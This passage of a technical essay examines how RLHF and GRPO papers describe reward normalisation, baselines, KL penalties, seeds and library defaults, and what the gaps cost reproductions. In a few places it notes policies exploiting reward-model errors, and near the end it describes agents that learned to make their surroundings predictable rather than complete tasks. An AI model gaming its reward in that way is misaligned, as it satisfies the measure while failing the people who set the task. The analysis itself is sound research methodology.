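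Even if the numbers are correct, the samples are small. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points for harmlessness, 17 for helpfulness and 18 for summaries. The PKU percentages are consistent with a sample of 300, which would give a margin of about 9 points, more than the 6.1-point difference. These margins account only for the choice of test prompts. Training the same model again could change the results further.

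### What else changed along with the baseline?

The contrastive method also changed the scale of the reward. The PPO implementation that the researchers started from divides rewards by a running standard deviation. They found that this deviation kept growing during training, which shrank the rewards and slowed learning, so they removed the division. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by

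$$c = \frac{\text{running mean of } r}{\text{running mean of } (r-\bar r_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $\bar r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average score of the reference responses. It is unclear whether the PPO runs in the comparison kept the division. If they did, the two methods had rewards on different scales, and the KL penalty restrained them to different degrees.

The factor $c$ can weaken the KL penalty because it multiplies only the reward. If the reference responses average 2 and the policy has improved to 3, then $c$ is 3, and the paper's KL coefficient of 0.05 is effectively 0.017. Early in training, the policy is still close to the starting model, so the denominator of $c$ is close to zero and $c$ can be very large or even negative.

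Subtracting the reference mean removes the effect of the scores' zero point, but multiplying by $c$ brings it back. If every score in the example were 5 points lower, the policy would average −2 and the references −3. Then $c$ would be −2, and the formula as printed would reward the worse responses. Working code presumably avoids this, but the strength of the reward would still depend on an arbitrary offset.

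Subtracting a reference score made no difference on its own in Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' experiments, so the contrastive method's gains may come more from the new scale than from the subtraction.

The paper explains the gains with a theorem that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the average contrastive reward shrinks on prompts where the reward model is unreliable, so training relies less on them. But the proof assumes that the new response and the reference are equally likely to get the same reward whether the new response is good or bad. This assumption usually fails at the start of training, when both responses come from the same model. If 90% of that model's responses are good and the reward model is perfect, the average difference in reward must be zero, but the theorem's formula gives 0.144.

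*Back to Basics* includes intermediate methods between PPO and RLOO, which help separate the effects of the changes. On HH with Llama, RLOO with four responses beats PPO by 32.1 points, but 20.3 of those points come from the first step, from PPO to vanilla policy gradient. That step keeps a value network as the baseline, so most of the gap does not come from replacing the value network. The first step accounts for a smaller share of the gap on Reddit summaries (2.8 of 10.3 points) and on HH with Pythia (7.2 of 14.5).

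The next step replaces the value network with a moving average and gives every token the total reward for the response instead of the reward still to come. Win rates rise by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points across the three columns. With 1,000 prompts, differences of up to about 4 points could be due to chance. If offsets that differ between prompts had done much harm, REINFORCE should have had lower win rates here, because a moving average cannot cancel them.

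RLOO with two responses adds a further 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points. This is the paper's best evidence for a per-prompt baseline, but RLOO also generates twice as many responses per prompt, which makes each update less noisy with any baseline. Going from two to four responses adds 3.7 points on summaries and 1.9 on HH with Llama, but loses 3.9 on HH with Pythia. A larger group should give a better baseline, so that loss suggests that a difference of about 4 points between single runs is weak evidence that one setting is better.

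P3O and PPO differ in more than their baselines. Wu and colleagues separately tested one of the other differences, the limit on updates. Without the limit, P3O eventually reached a slightly higher reward, but early in training it earned less reward for the same KL divergence. They didn't ask GPT-4 to judge the policies trained without the limit, so the limit's effect on preferences is unknown.

Tuning probably didn't favour P3O. The researchers tried five learning rates for PPO, chose the one with the best balance of reward and KL divergence, and used it for P3O without further tuning. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that both methods were trained on the same number of responses, which gave PPO twice as many different prompts.

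Some more recent ablations change fewer things at once. Yin and colleagues compared ways to normalise segment scores and varied only the normalisation statistics, so the gains can reasonably be attributed to normalisation. This evidence doesn't extend to the usual setup, in which each response gets a single score.

GRPO scored slightly higher than RLOO on Arena-Hard in Hu and colleagues' results. Response length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two methods' responses were almost equally long.

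### Distance from the reference model

A method can win comparisons simply because its policy has moved further from the reference model. In Wu and colleagues' head-to-head test, P3O's KL divergence was 9.83 per response and PPO's was 7.02. Per token, P3O's was about twice PPO's. PPO might have closed some of the gap with a lower KL coefficient or more training.

P3O earned more reward than the other method at equal KL divergence. The reward came from the model used in training, so this shows that P3O optimises that model's reward more efficiently, but it doesn't show that people would prefer its responses.

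Their online version of DPO earned almost the same average reward as P3O (−0.298 against −0.302), but its KL divergence was higher, at 12.01. DPO's responses beat P3O's in 49.5% of comparisons judged by the reward model, but in only 45.4% of those judged by GPT-4. A policy can evidently move further from the reference policy without losing reward, yet win less often under another judge.

Neither *Back to Basics* nor the paper on contrastive rewards gives KL divergences alongside its win rates. Huang and colleagues report KL divergences for their main runs but don't discuss how whitening affected them. Whitening could also change how far the policy moves from the reference policy by changing which response lengths are rewarded.

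### Checkpoints and seeds

Three of the four experiments used each method's highest-reward checkpoint for the preference evaluation. This comparison is fair if the reward model is reliable. But if the policy has started to exploit the reward model's errors, the highest-reward checkpoint can come after the responses have already got worse. A method that raises reward faster may then do worse in the evaluation than it would have a few hundred updates earlier.

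*Back to Basics* chose checkpoints by their reward on test prompts and appears to have measured win rates on the same prompts. Using the same prompts for both tends to inflate every method's win rate a little, and probably does so more for methods whose reward fluctuates more. The paper also says that it didn't study over-optimisation of the reward model or check its simulated win rates against human preferences.

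Huang and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint instead, which makes failed runs visible. Two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters failed, as described earlier, and choosing runs by reward wouldn't have excluded those two.

Those failures also show that a single run can mislead. Suppose half of all runs at that size fail, with or without whitening. An experiment with one whitened run and one unwhitened run would then pair a failure with a success half the time, and the difference would look like a large effect of whitening. The test prompts also add uncertainty. Wu and colleagues used 280 prompts for their reward measurements on HH. If GPT-4 judged P3O against PPO on the same number, the 57.0% win rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

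### Judges that resemble the reward model

A method can raise its win rate by exploiting errors that the judge shares with the reward model, but optimising the reward better can lower the win rate if the two favour different responses. Huang and colleagues measured how often GPT-3.5 agreed with their reward models about which of two summaries was better.

| Reward model | Agreement with GPT-3.5 | Agreement with human choices on validation data |
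|---|---|---|
| 1B | about 40% | 62.8% |
| 2.8B | 72.6% | 66.9% |
| 6.9B | 76.7% | 68.9% |

GPT-3.5 disagreed with the 1-billion-parameter reward model more often than it agreed, even though that reward model predicted human choices better than chance. A low win rate at this size may therefore partly reflect the disagreement. The two larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with people. The agreement rates for GPT-3.5 and for people may come from different comparisons, but they suggest that win rates judged by GPT-3.5 could overstate how much people would like the larger policies.

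The contrastive-reward experiments used two other reward models, UltraRM and PairRM, as extra judges. Both were trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that, according to the paper, includes most of the data used in the experiments. The paper treats this overlap as a reason to trust the two judges, but the overlap also makes them more likely to share errors with the reward models used in training.

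| Task | New method's win rate over PPO, UltraRM | New method's win rate over PPO, PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 54.4% | 77.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| PKU safety | 51.8% | 76.3% |

The two judges share training data but give different effect sizes on two of the three tasks. On the PKU dataset, the new method barely beats PPO under UltraRM but wins about three times out of four under PairRM. The ablation table also lists the UltraRM win rate on summaries with five references as 80.0%, not 74.0%.

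In a separate test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On MT-Bench, the contrastive method scored 6.90, PPO 6.88 and the starting model 6.83. The difference was larger on RED-EVAL, which measures how often harmful prompts succeed, with an average success rate of 4.3% for the contrastive method and 11.6% for PPO. These results are more consistent with the human votes on harmlessness than with a general improvement in quality.

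GPT-4 can also favour a confident answer that is wrong. Wu and colleagues asked it which of two responses was more helpful. In one published example, a user asks how to make soap at home, and P3O's response suggests freezing the ingredients and using deodorants. GPT-4 rated it above the alternatives, and its explanation cited the detailed description of different methods. PPO's response, about helping the local community, was no better. In another example, the user wants help choosing a city to move to. P3O's response names three cities, while PPO's is a question about whether the user has a particular job in mind. GPT-4 chose the direct suggestions, but some people might have preferred the question.

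## How do papers describe these choices?

In several of the experiments described so far, the researchers left out a step that readers need to interpret the result. Eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 show how such gaps arise. The baseline is easy to find in most of them, but it is often harder to find out which responses supplied the normalisation statistics, whether the reward includes the KL penalty, and how many times the researchers repeated the training.

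### Eleven papers

Five of the papers are from 2026. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin) trains reward models to resist manipulated text and then uses them for RLHF. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues) trains classifiers that label users' requests as safe or harmful. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues) trains models to state how confident they are in each sentence they write. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues) speeds up GRPO by discarding redundant responses. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou) compares variants of GRPO on school mathematics problems.

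| Paper | Reward normalisation and its data | Baseline | Advantage normalisation | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues | Fixed mean and spread, from the starting model's responses to the training prompts (main text) | Group mean (main text) | Over the whole batch (main text) | Not in main text |
| Hou | None described | Group mean (main text and appendix) | By each group's standard deviation, plus variants (main text and appendix) | Two seeds for most settings (main text) |
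| Yang and colleagues | None described | Group mean (main text) | By each group's standard deviation (main text) | One run (checklist) |
| Liu and colleagues | None in main text | Group mean (main text) | No division (main text) | Not in main text |
| Ferrao and colleagues | None described | Implied by the name GRPO | Not stated | Not stated for GRPO |

Of the five papers, only Tamber and colleagues use a reward model trained on comparisons of responses. The other four compute the reward by rules, sometimes using another model's judgement as one input. A rule already sets the reward's zero point and scale, so "none described" is not necessarily an omission.

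The six older papers, all covered in earlier sections, each give a formula or a clear description of their main step but leave something else unspecified.

| Paper | What the reader learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Scores have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses | That the code sets these constants twice |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Human-written summaries have a mean score of 0 | The score of an unfinished summary |
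| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Scores go through a logit and then whitening | Whose responses supply the statistics |
| *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, 2024 | The reference mean and the rescaling factor | Whether the PPO runs in the comparison divided rewards by a running standard deviation |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | The shift, and four seeds for the main runs | How whitening treats padding, and the number of seeds with whitening |
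| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Advantages share one divisor across the batch | How much results vary between seeds |

The older papers are included because they are relevant to normalisation or baselines, and the recent ones are a convenience sample of different kinds of work. Researchers who study these steps probably describe them better than most others. Because the papers are not a random sample, percentages calculated from the two tables would not hold for the literature as a whole.

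Tamber and colleagues come closest to a full description. In a few sentences of the main text, they give the normalisation data, the group size of four, the baseline and the batch-wide normalisation. But they don't specify there whether they subtracted the KL penalty, with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, from the reward or added it to the loss. That choice determines whether the reward normalisation affected the policy at all.

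If the penalty is in the loss, later steps undo the reward normalisation, so it changes only the plotted reward curves. Subtracting the group mean cancels the fixed mean, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation cancels the fixed standard deviation. If the penalty is part of the reward, normalisation affects the policy because it changes the balance between the score and the penalty. Tamber and colleagues say they normalised rewards to keep them comparable across models for analysis, which is consistent with either placement of the penalty.

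### When a name replaces the formula

Ferrao and colleagues introduce a table in their appendix as "the complete hyperparameter configuration" for their GRPO experiments. It has fourteen entries, including the group size (16), the KL coefficient (0.001) and the maximum gradient length (1.0). It omits advantage normalisation, the limit on probability ratios, the number of updates per batch and the random seed, which the rest of the paper doesn't give for GRPO either.

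Not every method described as GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A reader would probably assume this division because it is in the standard formula, but Liu and colleagues left it out and also say that they adopted GRPO.

The missing setting bears on Ferrao and colleagues' main comparison. Their full reward multiplies four numbers:

- 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0 for the format
- 1 or 0 for the right or wrong safety label
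- 1 or 0.5 for a description of the user's intent that has a suitable or unsuitable length
- 1, 0.5 or 0.1 for a good, decent or bad match between that description and one written by a person, with a language model as the judge

The next table shows how division would affect three groups of 16 responses. In each group, half the responses receive the higher reward and half the lower one, and all are perfectly formatted.

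| What separates the two halves | Rewards | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong label | 1 and 0 | ±0.50 | ±1 |
| Good or decent match | 1 and 0.5 | ±0.25 | ±1 |
| Suitable or unsuitable length, when every match is bad | 0.1 and 0.05 | ±0.025 | ±1 |

With division, a slightly imprecise description counts as much in its group as a wrong label does in another. Without division, the imprecise description counts half as much as the wrong label, and the length error in the last row counts a twentieth as much. Adding the length and intent rewards raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.818 to 0.836. That result may well hold with either setting, but the paper doesn't make clear how heavily training weighted the intent descriptions.

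It is also unclear how much the two scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Their 95% bootstrap intervals, 0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847, come from resampling test results, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. For direct preference optimisation, the researchers trained ten models per method, each on a newly sampled set of preference pairs. The F1 scores had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.013 for the two main methods. If single GRPO runs varied as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.018, about the size of the reported gain. GRPO runs might vary less, since they would all use the same data.

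The direct preference optimisation results also show how selecting a run can affect the main reported score. For the better method, the ten models averaged 0.795, while the model in the main results table, which the researchers selected on separate validation data, scored 0.812. The paper gives both numbers.

### One word, several operations

Researchers use "normalisation" for subtracting a mean, for dividing by a measure of spread, and for doing both. The table shows some of the phrases papers use and what they mean in context.

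| Phrase | Source | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| "we remove normalization" | Liu and colleagues | Stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, but still subtract its mean |
| "no advantage normalization" | Hou | The same |
| "advantage normalized by the group mean" | Hou | Subtract the group mean, then divide by it |
| "constant loss normalization" | Hou | Divide each response's loss by a constant instead of its length |
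| "normalize rewards" | Tamber and colleagues | Normalise with a mean and standard deviation estimated before training |
| "normalized advantage" | Yang and colleagues | Subtract the group mean and divide by the group's standard deviation |

Liu and colleagues follow their phrase with the formula $A_g = \rho_g - \bar\rho$, which shows that the mean is still subtracted. A reader who saw only the phrase might drop the mean as well. For a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, that would change the advantages from 0.75 and −0.25 to 1 and 0, and training would no longer make the wrong answers less likely.

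Hou's "normalized by the group mean" is easier to misread. It could mean subtracting the mean, which would give the correct answer in the same group an advantage of 0.75, or dividing the raw reward by the mean, which would give it 4. The appendix table alone doesn't make this clear, but Hou explains in the main text that this variant divides by the mean where standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the correct answer gets 3 and the others get −1.

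This variant also depends on checkable rewards, because their group mean is positive whenever any answer is correct. With a learned reward model, a group's mean might be −0.25, and dividing by it would make the better responses less likely.

Some methods instead map scores onto a range from 0 to 1, which is also commonly called normalisation. Fu and colleagues tested a version of this. The earlier group with scores of 1, 2, 2.5 and 4.5 shows how far the two meanings differ.

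| Meaning | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 | Scoring 2.5 | Scoring 4.5 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −1.18 | −0.39 | 0 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.36 |

If a programmer used the second meaning where the paper used the first, and kept the same KL coefficient, the penalty would be about 2.7 times as strong relative to the reward. Without a baseline, no response would receive a negative advantage.

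"Whitening" can likewise mean a step before the KL penalty, as in Llama 2, or one after it, as in OpenAI's code.

"Baseline" is ambiguous too. Tamber and colleagues train with an algorithm called REINFORCE++-baseline, where the word refers to the subtracted group mean, but in their results "Baseline" is the original Llama model without RLHF. Ferrao and colleagues use the word for the systems they compare against, and for a version of their reward that checks only format and label. They never use it to describe how they computed advantages.

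### What a correct formula can leave out

Yang and colleagues give the full formula for the GRPO advantage, which subtracts the group mean from the reward and divides by the standard deviation. The formula doesn't show whether the standard deviation is calculated with $G$ or $G-1$ in the denominator, a choice that changes every advantage by 7% for their groups of eight. It also omits the small constant that code usually adds to the standard deviation before dividing.

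A later step can have a larger effect. Yang and colleagues compute the advantages, then discard responses that resemble another response with the same advantage, and don't recompute the advantages for the rest. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and all eight have the right format. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and these sum to zero over the group. In the strictest setting the researchers tried, one answer of each kind remains, which raises the average advantage to 0.58 and gives correct answers three times as much total weight as wrong ones. Their chosen setting can keep several answers of each kind if the wording differs enough, so the effect there depends on how similar the answers are.

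Liu and colleagues also change the advantages after subtracting the mean. They ask the model to predict how faithful its own confidence scores are, and compute a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 that is higher when the prediction is accurate. If a response's faithfulness reward is above the group average, they multiply the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1+Z$. When $Z$ is 1, responses with rewards 0.2 above and 0.2 below the average get +0.4 and −0.2 for this part. A table can accurately list "group mean" for both papers, but someone who implemented only that would not reproduce either method.

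Hou's appendix shows how much a short table can help. It lists the standard settings once, followed by the changes for each variant:

| Variant | Loss divided by | Subtracts group mean? | Advantage divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | Response length | Yes | Standard deviation |
| GRPO, constant length | A constant | Yes | Standard deviation |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | Yes | Nothing |
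| Rejection-style update | A constant | No | Nothing |
| MaxRL | A constant | Yes | Group mean |

The table also shows that three of the four variants differ from standard GRPO in two or more settings, although Hou calls them "one-change variants". Dr. GRPO beat the standard run on both seeds, with accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% against 52.6%, but it changes both the loss and the advantage. To isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, a reader has to compare Dr. GRPO with the constant-length version.

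Even this table omits the constant, and the number of responses in each update is not always the 256 listed in the settings. According to the main text, the code removes groups with identical rewards, which left 184 responses at the start of one run and 144 in its last step. Hou doesn't specify whether the loss still divides by 256. If it divides by the number that remain, each response counts up to 1.8 times as much.

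According to Hou's limitations section, every configuration has two seeds except one part of the experiment with unreliable rewards. But the learning-rate comparison and the 52.6% reference for the GRPO variants each use only one seed.

### Main text, appendix or code

Ziegler and colleagues describe their reward normalisation in one sentence, which is accurate about the result. Their code normalises in two stages, before and after training the reward model, and a reader would need the code to know that the first stage exists. The constants from that stage include a gain that multiplies every score difference in the reward model's loss, so leaving it out could change how the reward model trains.

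Laboratory reports often describe some stages in much more detail than others. In Llama 2, Meta's researchers criticise the fine-tuning of closed models as "often not transparent or easily reproducible" and hope that their openness will let others reproduce fine-tuned models. They give the optimiser's settings for pretraining down to a stabilising constant of $10^{-5}$, and estimate the smallest model's carbon emissions at 31.22 tonnes. But the passage on whitening omits the source of the statistics and reports no experiment comparing training with and without whitening.

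Commercial secrecy explains part of this unevenness. Lambert says one purpose of his textbook is to distil research that often stays hidden inside large technology companies. The gaps in academic papers with public code probably come from page limits and reliance on library defaults, since secrecy can't explain them.

Appendices can contain details that change how a reader should interpret the main results. Yang and colleagues' main table compares their method, FastRL, with GRPO and other methods, and the main text attributes the accuracy gains to the choice of responses. According to an appendix, the code for those experiments kept the minibatch size fixed, so the number of policy updates per step also varied with the number of discarded responses and didn't match the other methods. A later version of the code kept the number of updates fixed instead. With four updates per step for each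 method, FastRL's best accuracy was comparable to GRPO's.

Liu and colleagues state in the main text that they don't divide by the standard deviation and that this worked better, and they refer readers to an appendix for the evidence. They also put the weights of the reward components in the appendix, though these matter more when there is no division.

Papers leave many settings unstated and rely on a library's defaults. Yang and colleagues list the learning rate, KL coefficient, group size and batch size, and use the defaults of EasyR1, a training library, for the rest, without giving its version number. For an extra experiment on locating objects in images, they switch to the defaults of verl. Ferrao and colleagues also name verl without a version, but give one (0.19.0) for the software they used to measure response times. Defaults can change between releases, so readers need the library's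 version or a copy of the configuration file to identify the settings.

Code can also record details that would be tedious to describe in prose. Hou's experiment with unreliable rewards flips a fixed share of the verdicts on mathematics answers. According to the appendix, the code decides each flip by hashing the seed, the flip rate, the response and the correct answer. This leaves the random numbers used for sampling untouched, so runs with and without flipped verdicts start from the same random stream. Hou also publishes the run records for the reported results, which would let a reader check settings that the paper leaves out.

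### What does a "Yes" on the NeurIPS checklist guarantee?

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has a checklist in which authors answer questions about their paper with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer. Yang and colleagues' paper includes a completed checklist, and four of the questions concern the details discussed here.

| Question, in brief | Answer | Justification or evidence in the paper |
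|---|---|---|
| Does the paper disclose everything needed to reproduce the main results? | Yes | The settings section and an anonymous link to the code |
| Are the data and code openly available, with instructions? | Yes | The same kind of link |
| Does the paper specify all the training details needed to understand the results? | Yes | The settings section, which leaves many values to EasyR1's defaults |
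| Does the paper report error bars or similar information? | No | One run for each main experiment, because of the cost |

Under the guidelines, the core of the paper should include enough detail for readers to appreciate the results, and the full details can go in an appendix, supplementary material or the code. Authors can therefore correctly answer "Yes" to the question on training details even if the paper never mentions advantage normalisation, as long as the code contains it.

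The question about reproducing the main results is stricter. To answer "Yes", authors must fully disclose the information that affects the main claims, whether or not they provide code, but they have to judge which information that is. Authors who consider division by the standard deviation a routine part of GRPO could leave it out and honestly answer "Yes", even though a reader who considers it a source of bias would regard the paper as incomplete.

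Yang and colleagues' settings section gives the batch size but not the minibatch size, and the two together determine the number of updates per step. In an appendix, they raise this number from four to sixteen and find that several competing methods lose accuracy late in training, so the setting can affect a comparison between methods. The appendix gives the minibatch size for these additional experiments, but not for the main ones.

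A "Yes" to the checklist's question about code doesn't guarantee that every reader can get the code. The checklist refers to an anonymous link for reviewers, while the abstract says that the source code "will be available" at a public address. The guidelines don't require authors to release code, only to provide some reasonable way to reproduce the work, which for a new algorithm can be a clear description.

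Authors may also fill in the form loosely. On safeguards for risky models or data, Yang and colleagues answer "No" and explain that the paper poses no such risks, although the guidelines reserve "N/A" for that situation. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that an answer and its justification can disagree in a published copy, so a reader should check the section that the justification cites.

The "No" on error bars is the most useful answer for interpreting the results, because its justification is where the paper discloses that each main experiment was run only once. After training on either of the two datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on separate benchmarks was about 1.3 points higher with FastRL than with GRPO. For comparison, the standard deviation across seeds in Ge and colleagues' mathematics experiments ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues also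 found gains with other models and algorithms, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern but doesn't show how much any one gain would change in a second run.

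## What does a missing detail cost someone reproducing the result?

A missing detail can have no measurable effect, or it can lead to a policy that drifts far from its reference model. Shengyi Huang and two sets of co-authors found examples of both when they reproduced OpenAI's early RLHF work. They had to recover some steps from the code and guess others. They didn't measure the effect of leaving out reward normalisation in either reproduction.

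### Matching the 2019 learning curves

In 2023, Huang and colleagues rewrote OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch and compared their version with the original on the style tasks, in which a policy learns to continue text in a positive or descriptive way. The learning curves were nearly identical.

Even running the original was difficult. It needs TensorFlow 1.x and a machine with eight V100 graphics processors, each with 32 gigabytes of memory. Only Amazon rented out such a machine, at $31.21 an hour. Some of OpenAI's data was corrupt or missing, so the researchers substituted similar public datasets. They didn't try to reproduce the summarisation results because one run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, and training was brittle. In the run they had, the reward rose, but the policy didn't become the "smart copier" that Ziegler and colleagues had described.

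The next table lists details from this project and from the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation system.

| Detail | How the researchers settled it | Reported effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's version of the Adam optimiser | Compared the two libraries' code | Policy moved about six times as far early in training |
| Dividing logits by the sampling temperature | Read the 2019 code | KL divergence rose too fast and performance fell |
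| Normalising scores before reward model training as well as after | Read the 2019 code | Not tested |
| A padding token distinct from the end-of-text token | Followed OpenAI's setup | Models often fail to stop |
| A score of −1 for unfinished summaries | Guessed from the 2019 work | Not tested |
| Going through the prompts about 8.6 times | Guessed from the number of episodes | Not tested |
| Padding prompts on the left or the right | Measured both | Average score changes by 0.0005 |

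The temperature row concerns logits, the numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a logit 1 higher than the other, its probability is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 81% at 0.7. Code that samples at 0.7 but computes log-probabilities at 1 therefore calculates the KL penalty for a different policy from the one that generated the text. The evidence that this matters comes from an informal test.

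The evidence on Adam is stronger. Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of the original code, then replayed them with the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam. PPO's limit on probability ratios took effect for 2.0% of tokens with PyTorch's version, compared with 0.5% with TensorFlow's, and the largest ratio was 1.81 compared with 1.23. A custom optimiser that followed TensorFlow's formula brought the approximate KL divergence to within 1% of the original.

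The two optimisers performed about equally well on the smallest GPT-2 model, but on the largest, GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence. In one run it reached 17.5, compared with the code's target of 6. Someone who had reproduced every reward step correctly could see such a spike and wrongly blame the normalisation.

Whitening also differs between the two libraries because TensorFlow's variance function divides by the number of values $n$, while PyTorch's divides by $n-1$ by default. In the researchers' example with nine rewards, the smallest becomes 0.05 after whitening with one formula and 0.14 with the other. For a batch of 10,000 tokens, the two standard deviations differ by only 0.005%, so the choice of formula is harmless in PPO's large batches, but not in GRPO's small groups.

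### Rebuilding the summarisation system

The 2024 project by Huang and colleagues started from OpenAI's 2020 paper. They trained 36 models: a supervised model, a reward model and a PPO policy at each of three sizes with each of four seeds. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage. Larger models did better, as in the original, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released.

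The reproduction found the same main pattern despite the gaps in the original description, but this doesn't show that every guess made to fill them was right. The reproduction used different base models and a different tokeniser, so its results couldn't match OpenAI's exactly, and a wrong guess with a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

The 2020 paper gives the distribution of the initial weights in the reward model's last layer as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Huang and colleagues call this a typo because the code has $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, but the two agree if the paper's number is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, a programmer who read the paper's number as a standard deviation would make the initial weights 45 times too small.

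Neither project measured the separate effect of leaving out reward normalisation. The 2023 project matched the whole system at once. The 2024 project compared runs with and without whitening, but it didn't test training without the shift that gives human summaries an average score of 0. That test would need several reward models, because the shift is large for some seeds and small for others. It would also need to record how often responses end properly, because the shift changes how severe the fixed score of −1 is for those that don't.

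### The same name, different defaults

When a paper relies on a library's defaults, a reader reproducing the result gets the defaults of whichever version they install. The release list for Hugging Face's *TRL* has nearly 100 entries, from 0.0.1 to 1.12.0. According to the announcement *TRL v1.0*, the developers deliberately spread the incompatible changes for version 1.0 over earlier releases. The announcement lists RLOO and GRPO among the stable trainers but not PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's papers.

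Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives these defaults for a development version from June 2026, after release 1.6.0:

| Setting | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor for advantages | Each group's standard deviation | The batch's standard deviation, or none |
| KL coefficient | 0 | Any positive value |
| Divisor for the loss | Number of response tokens in the batch | Response length, a constant and others |
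| Several rewards | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
| Responses cut off by the length limit | Included in the loss | Excluded |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | Any other group size |

Unlike the original GRPO, TRL's defaults include no KL penalty and don't divide each response's loss by its length. A paper that describes its method as "GRPO with TRL's defaults" is therefore describing a different algorithm from the one in the DeepSeekMath paper.

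At least one of these defaults has changed. In 2025, Vojnovic and Yun gave TRL's default KL coefficient as 0.04. A script that doesn't set the coefficient would train with a KL penalty under the old default but not under the new one.

The logged statistic `reward_std` has also changed meaning. In older Hugging Face documentation, it is the average of the standard deviations within each group, whereas in the June 2026 version it is the standard deviation over the whole batch. For the earlier example of two prompts with group standard deviations of 0.1 and 2.0, the old definition gives 1.05 and the new one gives 1.42. Unlike the old figure, the new one also depends on each prompt's arbitrary zero point. Someone comparing an old log with a new one could wrongly conclude that the rewards differ.

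Whether an omitted normalisation step matters also depends on these settings, because GRPO's default divisor cancels any fixed rescaling of the scores. If a paper describes neither the normalisation nor the divisor, the reader cannot tell whether the raw scale of the rewards affects the updates.

Documentation can also leave a default unclear. TRL can correct for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the policy. Hugging Face's parameter list gives the default correction as `sequence_mask`, which drops whole responses when the difference is too large, but its explanation of the same setting gives the default as `token_truncate`, which limits the weights of individual tokens.

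RLOO has different defaults in TRL, which neither clips the rewards nor normalises the advantages unless the user turns these on, according to Mintlify's *RLOO trainer*. Hugging Face ambiguously describes RLOO's baseline as the average of all other samples "in the batch", but the code in Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* averages only over the other responses to the same prompt.

That code has an example with three prompts and four responses each. The first prompt's responses score 1, 2, 5 and 8, and the third prompt's score 3, 4, 7 and 10. With the correct baseline, which is the average score of the other three responses to the same prompt, the responses scoring 5 and 7 both have an advantage of 1.33. If a programmer averaged over the other 11 responses in the batch instead, their advantages would be 0 and 2.18. Training would no longer make the response scoring 5 more likely, even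 though it is above average for its prompt.

In OpenRLHF, reward normalisation may not appear in the training command. One of its examples runs the reward model on a separate server and sets `--reward.normalize_enable` in the command that starts that server. A published training script could therefore be complete and still not show whether the scores it receives are already normalised.

Some settings are even harder to find. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* collects TRL settings for reproducing published methods. For GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response, the index sets the KL coefficient to zero and cites a comment on a proposed change to verl's code as the source.

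### A group of four that contains 200 samples

A group's size doesn't always determine how many values are used to compute its mean and standard deviation. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, using only checkable rewards. Each group had four attempts at the same task, each with up to 50 steps.

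A reader would probably assume that the normalisation used four values, one per attempt. By default, however, the training code treated every step as a separate sample and computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group, up to 200 values. With the sample standard deviation, the largest possible normalised value among $n$ samples is

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n},$$

or 1.5 for four samples and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of between 5 and 9 in size, which would be impossible with four samples. A reader who had only the paper's group size and a log of the advantages could have detected the pooling in the same way.

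In these experiments, the agent received a reward for completing the task and a small reward when its predictions of what it would observe next became more accurate. When all four attempts failed, the prediction reward could supply most of the differences within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged them to the same scale as the differences in any other group. Reducing the prediction reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, because the division cancelled the weight. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable, and their success rate fell to 1% or less at each of the three weights Wang tried. Without the division, they performed about as well as agents with no prediction reward.

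Someone reproducing such a result needs to know what counts as one sample and how large the constant in the divisor is, as well as the advantage formula and the reward weight. Wang's code adds $10^{-6}$ to the standard deviation, which is far too small to limit the enlargement caused by dividing by a small standard deviation.

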